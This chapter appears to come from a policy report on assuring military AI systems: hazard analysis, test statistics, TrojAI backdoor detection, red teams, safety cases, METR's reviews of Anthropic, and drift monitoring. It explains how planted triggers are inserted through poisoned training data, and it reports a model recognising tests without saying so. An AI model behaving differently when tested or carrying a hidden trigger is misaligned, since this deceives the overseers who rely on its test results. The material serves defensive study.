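- Sulaman and colleagues analysed a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision. STPA produced 22 hazards, 11 of which had no match in the FMEA results. FMEA produced 21, eight of which had no match in the STPA results.
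- Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse train doors, car brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements and FMEA 33%. A third method, fault trees, produced 23%. STPA also took longest, at 116 minutes on average, compared with 94 and 88.

The eight hazards that only FMEA found contradict the claim that STPA finds everything, and the students' times contradict the claim about cost. The students' percentages add up to 100, so they compare the lengths of the three lists and don't show what share of the real dangers each method found.

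Counts also don't show how the methods differ in what they find. Rismani and colleagues identified only through STPA that one team might send its requirements to another too late, which no test of the finished model would have revealed. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) reports that STPA with a security extension helped analysts identify more hazards than a variant of FMEA, though it could take longer. Standard STPA may be too coarse for machine learning. According to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), it missed some hazards that an extended version found by also examining how developers train the system.

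Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to AI agents that write code inside a typical leading AI company. They found that a monitoring system that takes 30 minutes to react may be too slow for the agents it monitors. They also found someone in the public record who could expand a model's use, but nobody who could reduce it. They worked from public documents, so a real company may have filled that gap privately. An agency can get firmer answers by doing the same analysis with its internal documents.

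Having a language model do the analysis can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes such a tool, whose developers also applied STPA to it. They identified hazards such as an unrecorded call to the model and a report emailed with errors still unresolved. Using the drafting model to analyse its own system would be especially unwise, because it might leave out the same things in both jobs.

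### Failures between systems

Two systems can each pass their tests and still fail together. Suppose the drafting agent orders extra satellite passes wherever the detector has flagged launchers. Each search of the forest produces about 100 false flags, so two searches produce about 200 and four produce about 400. If the agent treats more flags as a sign of an enemy build-up, it will order more passes. The reported threat then doubles each time, even though the detector's error rate stays the same. Counting flags per search instead of total flags would prevent this.

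Systems can also fail together because they share a model. Suppose three allies each run a detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary image tiles. All three will wrongly flag the same tile one time in a million if their errors are independent, but one time in a hundred if they use the same detector on the same images. Agreement among three countries may therefore give a commander no more evidence than a single detector would.

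Adversaries' systems can also form a feedback loop. Suppose one side's system responds to each enemy move with one *a* times as large, and the enemy's system responds with one *b* times as large. Each full exchange multiplies the level of activity by *ab*, so the crisis grows if *ab* is greater than 1. If *a* is 1.5, the crisis dies down when *b* is 0.6, but when *b* is 0.8, activity grows by 20% per exchange and reaches about six times its original level after ten exchanges. Diplomats would have ten days to intervene before that point if each exchange took a day, but five minutes if each took 30 seconds.

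An agency can test how strongly its own system responds (a), but the enemy keeps its system's response (b) secret, and a software update may change it. Real responses are also less regular than a and b imply. Simulations are a poor substitute for knowing b, although threats provoked escalation more often than compliance in Payne's crisis games between language models.

### The stock market crash of May 2010

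The best-documented failure between automated systems happened in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the two US market regulators, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 p.m. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts, then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day at its lowest point, and some shares briefly sold for a cent.

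The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The contracts' price steadied and began to recover, and most shares were back near their earlier levels by about 3 p.m. The regulators' account of what triggered the fall is disputed. The exchange's operator thought the fund's order was too small to explain it, and US prosecutors later blamed a London trader's fake orders for part of it.

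Whatever triggered the loop, it could form without any program malfunctioning. In STPA's terms, the fund's program had a faulty process model because it used trading volume to estimate how many contracts the market could absorb. An agent that uses the number of flags to estimate enemy strength could make the same kind of mistake.

The mechanism of the crash applies to war better than the remedy does. A single exchange could halt all trading in those contracts, but no authority can pause both sides in a war. The stock exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards, whereas a missile strike can't be undone. But most military actions take minutes or hours, and people still approve many of them, so a loop may have less chance to build. The crash is therefore weak evidence of how likely such a failure is between enemies. It is a closer guide to what could happen among an agency's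 own systems, or among those of allies, where somebody could have the authority to stop them all.

### What nobody can list in advance

Each of these methods depends on what its users know or can imagine. Analysts who didn't know that the Navy's software could substitute a live missile might never have written that scenario. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA's four categories of unsafe action are provably complete, but analysts can still miss unsafe actions within a category. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same sources. The problem is worst in systems of organised complexity, which have too many interacting parts for anyone to follow at once.

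The car-braking study allows a rough estimate of how much analysts miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the same way, if two methods find hazards independently,

hazards missed by both ≈ (found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both

In that study, STPA alone found 11 hazards, FMEA alone found 8, and 11 appeared on both lists, so the estimate is 11 × 8 ÷ 11 = 8 missed hazards, in addition to the 30 listed. The true number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the obvious hazards. The formula also leaves out kinds of hazards that neither method could reveal.

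The usual reply is that an agency can limit the consequences of a failure without predicting its cause. STPA itself allows requirements of the form "if this hazard occurs, do this to limit the loss". *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, by the commission that advised Congress on AI and national security (NSCAI), acknowledges that it is hard to anticipate where an AI system's competence ends. It recommends designing whole systems so that a failure in one part does limited damage.

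Suppose a targeting system can order no more than five strikes an hour, and people need two hours to notice that something is wrong. The system can order at most ten bad strikes in that time, whether the cause is an enemy decoy, a faulty update or something nobody has imagined. At 40 strikes an hour, the limit would be 80. The pause in the 2010 crash also didn't depend on knowing the cause, since falling prices alone triggered it.

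This is a good reply, but it still requires foresight, because someone has to decide which consequences to limit. An agency that thinks only about civilian deaths may set no limit on how many satellites its agents can divert. The limit also has to keep working when the system fails, so it should run on separate software, as a runtime monitor does. And a limit of five strikes an hour may be too low when the enemy really does have 50 launchers ready to fire.

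Limits on the number of actions an AI system can take also don't help when one action is enough to cause a catastrophe. A strike on the wrong country's forces could start a war, and a false warning could persuade a president to launch nuclear weapons. An agency can't rely on catching such an error after it happens, so it should not let an AI system take these actions on its own.

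## Testing for rare and hidden failures

Hazard analysis can reveal that the loitering munition might attack a logging lorry, but the agency has to run trials to learn how often it will. Rare failures are hard to measure because testers may run thousands of trials without seeing one. Failures that an enemy has planted are even harder to measure because they may never appear in ordinary trials.

### What a clean record proves

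If the munition fails at a true rate p, and no trial's result affects another's, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so it is evidence that p is small. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

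| Clean trials, with no failures | Failure rates that testers can rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | Above about 14% |
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

(With only 20 trials the approximation is slightly too high, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

The pass marks in the invented test plan for the munition therefore require very different numbers of trials. Showing that it attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles takes about 30,000 trials without such an attack. "Breaks off in every trial" is a weaker requirement than it sounds if the testers run 20 surrender trials, because a munition that ignores one surrender in ten still has a 12% chance of passing. The barrier-function monitor on the X-62A succeeded in all 14 of its flight tests. Those tests alone can't rule out a failure rate of 19%, so most of the confidence in such a monitor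 has to come from the proof behind it.

Testers who demand a perfect record can also reject good systems. A munition that fails once in 100,000 trials is ten times better than the pass mark of one failure in 10,000, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. If testers allow one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 47,000 trials. They should decide how many failures to allow before they start, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad munition extra chances to pass.

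### When the conditions change

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers photograph 30 lorries 1,000 times each and the detector makes no mistakes. They have 30,000 results, but pictures of the same lorry tend to give the same result. If m is the number of pictures per lorry and ρ is the correlation between results for the same lorry, the pictures are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

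independent trials. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 pictures are worth about 300, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Photographing more lorries would help much more than taking more pictures.

The trials must also come from the same mix of conditions as the munition will meet in use. When that mix changes, engineers call it distribution shift. A failure rate is an average, and the average moves with the mix. For example, a munition might attack 1 in 200,000 civilian vehicles in summer and 1 in 200 in snow. If all 30,000 trials took place in summer, it would have an 86% chance of passing without a failure. If a tenth of the vehicles it meets are in snow, its real rate is

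0.9 × 1/200,000 + 0.1 × 1/200 = 0.0005045

or about 1 in 2,000. No number of further summer trials would reveal this.

A new sensor can have the same effect everywhere at once, since it slightly alters every image the detector receives. Enemy behaviour is a worse problem because the enemy chooses conditions deliberately. Perhaps only one launcher in 10,000 happens to stand in a position where the detector can't recognise it, but once the enemy discovers that position, it will put every launcher in it.

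One remedy is to test each condition separately, but ten conditions at 30,000 trials each would take 300,000 trials. Adding a second barrier may require less testing. If the detector wrongly picks out at most 1 civilian vehicle in 100, and a separate radar check lets through at most 1 in 100 of those mistakes, the munition attacks at most about 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000. 300 trials without a failure could support the radar check's figure, but each trial has to use a vehicle that has already fooled the detector, because some vehicles, such as a lorry carrying a long steel pipe, might fool both.

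### Average and consistent performance

Suppliers usually advertise a model's average score on a single attempt, which can hide how often it will fail someone who relies on it repeatedly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both for 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill with different details.

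The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this measure of consistency, the same five models averaged 86%. Some other models' scores dropped much further. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on consistency, at 63.0% against 92.4%. Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for a few points of the consistency gap.

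If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Testers need to repeat questions to find the intermittent errors and vary the details to find the permanent ones. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had only one troublesome version out of four, so a tester who tried a single version would often have missed it.

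Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause, which should worry an agency that wants a general-purpose model to count vehicles under trees. Giving a model more time to reason helped little on vision tasks. It raised the consistency of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

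These figures are evidence that two models with similar averages can differ a great deal in reliability, so an agency should ask for both numbers. They don't predict error rates in an agency's daily work, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail. People working without tools got 91% right on the one question they tried from each family, and nobody measured how consistent they were.

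### Triggers that an enemy has planted

A hidden trigger is a feature of the input that makes a model give an answer an attacker has chosen. The attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data. For example, a small share of the launcher detector's training tiles could show launchers with a particular pattern painted on the roof, all labelled "lorry". The network would learn to recognise launchers but to classify those with the pattern as lorries.

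A clean test record doesn't protect against this kind of attack. The detector could pass 30,000 trials because none of the launchers carried the pattern, then miss every launcher the enemy had painted with it. The attacker doesn't need access to the agency, since developers often start from public data or models someone else trained.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to find such triggers in finished models. Work began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Evaluators led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology trained sets of models, some clean and some with triggers. Research teams practised on one set and submitted detection programs, which the evaluators ran on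 models the teams had never seen. The programs ran without internet access or human help. The rounds started with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and language models.

Two ways of looking for triggers emerged:

- **Weight analysis** examines the model's parameters without running the model. A program learns which statistical patterns separate known clean models from known poisoned ones, then looks for them in a new model. It is fast, but it needs a good set of reference models and works much less well on large ones.
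- **Trigger inversion** works backwards from the answer. A program searches for a small change that, added to many different inputs, always produces the same wrong result. Turning a launcher into a lorry should take a large change to the picture. If one small patch does it on almost every tile, the model probably contains a trigger. This takes far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful method.

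The evaluators scored each program by the chance that it would rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In a 2024 round on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' best programs each scored 1. When the evaluators tried the same four programs on 12 models with less dependable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made little difference to most programs. Still, an enemy might be satisfied with a trigger that hides a launcher only 30% of the time.

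Detection programs also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned shortcuts. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans, and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. The launcher detector's reliance on roads is the same kind of weakness. These false alarms are still useful, because an enemy can exploit a shortcut even if nobody planted it.

Other false alarms only waste time. If few models are poisoned, false alarms may outnumber correct ones, just as most of the launcher detector's flags in the forest were wrong. Someone has to review what the program found after each alarm, and the reconstructed triggers can be hard to interpret. In a related competition, 92% of people could identify a clownfish from the images that one TrojAI team's tool produced, but only 3% could identify an apple.

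Reese and colleagues describe several unsolved problems. Programs tuned to one round often did worse on the next, and moving from images to text took a lot of new work. Repairing a poisoned model reduces the threat, but nobody can be certain that the trigger has gone. They describe large language models as a security crisis, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which leaves too many possibilities to search. The programme did not cover the largest models, reasoning models or agents. An agency can therefore use TrojAI's methods to screen the launcher detector, but they offer little assurance about the model that drafts the assessment. For that model, the agency has to rely more on knowing where the data and parameters came from, and on limiting the harm a bad draft can cause.

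### Red teams and test ranges

A red team is a group of experts who try to make a system fail, as an enemy would. For the launcher detector, they might build plywood decoys, drape nets over real launchers, or park lorries in the same formation as launchers. For the drafting model, they might plant a false report in the archive. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated AI red team or certification body to test models before critical use.

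A red team can prove that a failure exists, and a single example may be enough to stop a deployment, but it can't measure how often the failure will happen. If 20 of its 50 decoys fool the detector, 40% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in war, because the team chose decoys it expected to work. The 3/n bound also doesn't apply when a red team finds no failures. That result depends on the team's skill, how long it had, and whether it could see the model's parameters or only its answers. An agency should require the team to report all three.

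A test range is an area where testers can operate the whole system with real sensors, vehicles, weather and jamming. It can expose problems that don't appear in a set of images, such as a camera that ices up or an operator who misreads the screen. But each trial is slow and expensive. Forty flights without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 7%, and the result would apply only to the terrain and season in which they were flown. NSPM-11 includes plans for an AI test range, but adding sites with different terrain would be more useful than flying more trials at one site.

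The three kinds of test work best together. The red team finds a decoy that fools the detector, range tests confirm that the decoy also works against a real sensor, and tests on a large set of recorded or simulated images measure how much the error rate changes when such decoys are common. The simulation needs checking against range results, since targets can be easier to detect in a simulated forest than in a real one.

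Language models are harder to test because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in 2026 that one model sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

### Retesting after an update

Test results describe one version of a system, and suppliers replace versions quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison they published that November had come out in between. By then, Google had also retired a model they used while writing the questions and redirected requests for it to its successor, so an agency still using the old name would have received answers from a different model.

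Newer versions usually do better, but not necessarily at every level of reasoning effort. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% for consistency, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. At low effort, it scored 74.3%, compared with 80.9% for GPT-6 Astra, though that difference could be due to chance. If an agency tests a model at one setting and then switches to a cheaper setting, its test results don't cover the setting it is using.

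Repeating every trial is the safest response to an update, but 30,000 trials on a range at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. That is about six weeks of round-the-clock testing, longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models.

A regression test is much quicker. Testers keep a fixed collection of past failures and critical cases, and run every new version on it to check whether an old fault has come back. The test can't find a new kind of fault, and if developers see the collection, they may end up tuning the system to pass. TrojAI's evaluators avoided this problem by keeping their test models secret.

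As a compromise, testers can run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 recorded and labelled images and have people examine only the ones where the versions disagree. If there are 90, an analyst can check them in a day. This supports nearly the same claim as a full retest, provided the images still resemble current conditions. It doesn't cover anything that depends on live interaction, such as an operator's reaction to a new display.

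Agencies could also reuse one another's test results. The Belfer Center's *Agile AI Partnerships* proposes a tool called SMART, which would place each use of AI on a grid by its risk, its similarity to other uses and how much testing it has had. An agency could then draw on results from similar cases. This makes sense for properties that don't change with the setting, such as whether the software keeps proper logs. It is riskier for accuracy, because two uses can sound alike but give a detector very different images. A detector that counts lorries well in a port may still miss launchers in a forest. The proposal nonetheless includes using results from low-risk applications to streamline the testing of higher-risk ones. The borrowing agency should at least run a few hundred trials of its own, which would expose a large difference in error rates.

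Pentagon programme offices get little help in choosing among these methods. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI project through the planning stage of the department's main process for buying software. The core rules gave weak or no direction on what should trigger retraining or how to manage a model whose performance drifts. Other guidance filled some gaps but was scattered across documents that programme offices must interpret themselves. Directive 3000.09 is clearer, since it requires new tests after a change, but it covers only weapons. The testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered could fill the remaining gaps if they set rules for updates.

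### The Pentagon's capacity to check tests

The armed services run most weapons tests themselves. An independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. He said the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

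The effects appear in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | – |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, so the breakdown probably leaves some out. The office dropped a third of its programmes, but the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the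 office's work, so Hegseth's complaint had some basis. But if the remaining staff lack the expertise to judge what they are reviewing, the cuts went well beyond removing duplication.

Oversight is thinnest where AI projects are likely to move fastest. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier". This fast route skips some of the usual steps. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes. Some staff worried that the services could choose the fast route to avoid testing requirements.

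The office has also depended on outside analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre that manages much of its test data. CBS News reports that the institute received notice ending all its work for the office. GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. Losing access particularly hampers AI testing, because comparing a new version with an old one requires the old data.

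Testing faces obstacles besides money and staff. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the services involve testers earlier, test repeatedly during development, and use digital twins, which are detailed software copies of a weapon. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on getting continuous feedback from users. Testing throughout development suits AI because the system will keep changing after delivery.

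A separate Pentagon office has had the job of overseeing responsible use of AI since 2022. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Outsiders can now check less of this work. Terrill (2026) writes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E has removed all its public reports from its website, and that two Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in August to demand an explanation. Without such reports, people who hear that a weapon passed its tests may be unable to find out whether it passed 30 trials or 30,000.

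## Deciding whether to field a system, and monitoring it afterwards

Before an agency uses a system, someone has to judge whether the trials, the hazard analysis and the legal review together cover the intended use, even if the system has completed 30,000 trials without a failure. Engineers set out that judgment in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

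### Claims, evidence and rebuttals

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a test result, a proof or a record, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. For opaque AI systems, most of the evidence has to come from watching what the system does, because nobody can prove its behaviour from its design. Reviewers then look for rebuttals, which engineers call defeaters.

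Here is a short, invented case for the loitering munition that carries the launcher detector. The main claim is that version 3, used in the northern forest between May and September, attacks at most 1 in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets. Four smaller claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rebuttal | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector wrongly picks out at most 1 civilian vehicle in 100 | No errors on 300 different vehicles | Testers worked only in dry weather | Commanders may not launch it in rain |
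| The radar check lets through at most 1 in 100 of those mistakes | No errors on 300 vehicles | None of the 300 had fooled the detector | None |
| Conditions in use match the tests | Software blocks launches outside the forest and season | Refugees may arrive in vehicles of a kind nobody tested | Staff review the traffic every week |
| The munition in use is the tested version | Software checks the version before launch | The supplier could update the radar separately | The check covers the radar too |

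The argument multiplies the first two figures: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

The case fails because of the rebuttal in the second row. The detector made no mistakes in its 300 trials, so the testers had no misidentified vehicles on which to try the radar and used ordinary lorries instead. Suppose the radar lets through half the vehicles that the detector does misidentify, such as lorries carrying long steel pipes. The munition could then attack 1 in 200 civilian vehicles, fifty times the claimed rate, even though every test result in the table is accurate.

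This rebuttal shows that nobody knows whether the munition is dangerous, which is enough to withhold approval. The agency could have a red team build lorries to fool the detector and repeat the radar trials on them. It could also weaken the claim to 1 in 100, which the evidence does support, and use the munition only where no civilians drive.

A careful reviewer would also check how the confidence levels combine. Each set of 300 clean trials supports its figure with 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one figure is wrong could be as high as 10%. About 370 clean trials for each figure would reduce that limit to 5%.

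People who write assurance cases usually want approval, so they tend to look for support and overlook rebuttals. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. *Defeater Cards* (2026) cites researchers who have tried using language models to suggest rebuttals. This could help, provided that people or other models also check any case the model helped write.

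### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation group METR has tested several arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic also lists possible rebuttals, such as that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

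Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this argument for METR in October, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

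If reviewers agree that the risk is low because a model can't do much harm, that reason weakens with each more capable version, even if every test gives the same result as before. An agency's approval should therefore state the claim it mainly depends on, and should lapse when that claim no longer holds.

METR's other reviews were also mixed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

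In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. She writes that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her objection applies more to a model that drafts intelligence assessments than to a munition, because an agency can at least make a numerical claim about a munition and test it.

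### Who approves a system, and who can waive a rule

Directive 3000.09 names the officials who approve autonomous weapons, but no public rule is as specific for most other military AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review, describes how the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides guidance on responsible AI, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. The service or agency that runs an office would therefore probably decide whether to use the launcher detector there.

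Since January 2026, these organisations have been under strong pressure to move quickly. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the CDAO to arrange with suppliers to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this deadline is to be "a primary procurement criterion". He gave the same status to objectivity, by which he means truthful answers without ideological tuning, but not to reliability. The CDAO must also rank many of the department's AI projects by speed and impact.

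Hegseth said the department must eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, certification, and permission to run software on military networks. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the team doing this work belongs to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering and can refer obstacles to the deputy secretary.

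The board may be able to waive a wide range of requirements. These could include Directive 3000.09, because it is departmental policy rather than statute and the strategy doesn't exempt it. But the directive has its own waiver process, which runs through the deputy secretary, and the board may not be entitled to bypass that process. The Senate's draft defence bill would remove the doubt by writing the senior review into law. The board presumably can't waive NSPM-11's order to test AI, because that order comes from the president, but it may be able to waive the department's own rules on how much testing is enough.

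The same official, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board, has overseen the CDAO since August 2025, and is one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before development. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division also has a mixed task, which officials described to GAO as speeding up adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring while streamlining policy barriers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Officials whose superiors judge them on speed have a similar conflict of interest when they review a weak assurance case.

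The January strategy is stricter about withholding data than about waiving tests. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, but the strategy doesn't require the board to justify or even record a waiver. The lapsed 2024 framework required a written finding and a public count of waivers. The board may still choose to keep good records. A useful waiver record would identify the requirement waived, the exact version and use of the system, the reason, the official who accepted the risk, and an expiry date. For example, a waiver might allow commanders to launch the munition for 30 days in October, before anyone has tested it where the trees are bare, but only in areas with no civilian roads.

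Agencies also need records to learn from one another. After reviewing 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies, GAO recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and the agencies agreed.

### What delay costs

Hegseth's case for speed is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay can certainly kill people. Suppose the launcher detector would save four lives a month by finding launchers before they fire, so a two-month test costs eight lives. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the detector has a fault that would kill 60 people before anyone stopped it, and that the test has a 75% chance of revealing such a fault. On average, the test then saves

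0.2 × 0.75 × 60 = 9 lives

and is only just worth the wait. If the detector would save six lives a month, the test would cost more lives than it saved. Keeping an old model in use while testing a new one also has a cost, because newer models are usually more reliable.

In peacetime the same calculation favours testing, because no launchers are firing and a two-month delay would lead to few deaths or none. Yet Hegseth told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". The best argument for his instruction is that nobody knows when a war will start. The United States went to war with Iran seven weeks after he issued the strategy, and a detector still in testing would not have helped on the first day. An agency can reduce this problem by asking suppliers for access to a model before its public release, which would give testers more than 30 days.

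Supporters of testing reply that rushing may save no time, because operators won't use a system they don't trust. According to GAO, the Pentagon made the same argument in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, that trust speeds adoption by overcoming hesitancy. The West Point experiment gives this argument some support, but the word "tested" was enough to win the cadets' trust, so the argument favors advertising tests more than running them. The stronger reason to run tests is that a faulty system can kill people.

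### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO asked officials from ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the NGA and Cyber Command, about one AI project each, with projects including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Many of the questions concerned six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that officials understood the tenets to be important, but that they weren't rules (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

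Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not match the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and the other seven expected that someone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

The six who had identified risks are less of a concern than the four whose teams had identified none, because any system used in war has risks and those four teams may not have looked hard enough. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, since a team has to plan for logs and staff before deployment. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet.

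The sample is also very small. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and EconoTimes adds that officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had chosen its ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would fit a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GAO warns against generalising from the survey. The officials answered between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy, so their answers can't reflect its effects.

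GAO's department-wide findings don't depend on the survey's sample. The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but NPR reports that it had done neither by 22 October. The survey response most relevant to intelligence work came from the Marine Corps, which said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

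### Monitoring after fielding

Drift is a gradual change that makes a system's test results less relevant. Staff can look for it in the inputs, the outputs and the errors. One common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of test inputs in category i, and aᵢ is the share now. If 10% of the test images showed snow and 40% of this month's do, the index is

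(0.4 − 0.1) ln(0.4/0.1) + (0.6 − 0.9) ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.54

By convention, an index value above 0.25 is a large shift. The index shows only that the images have changed, so someone still has to check whether the detector makes more mistakes on the new ones.

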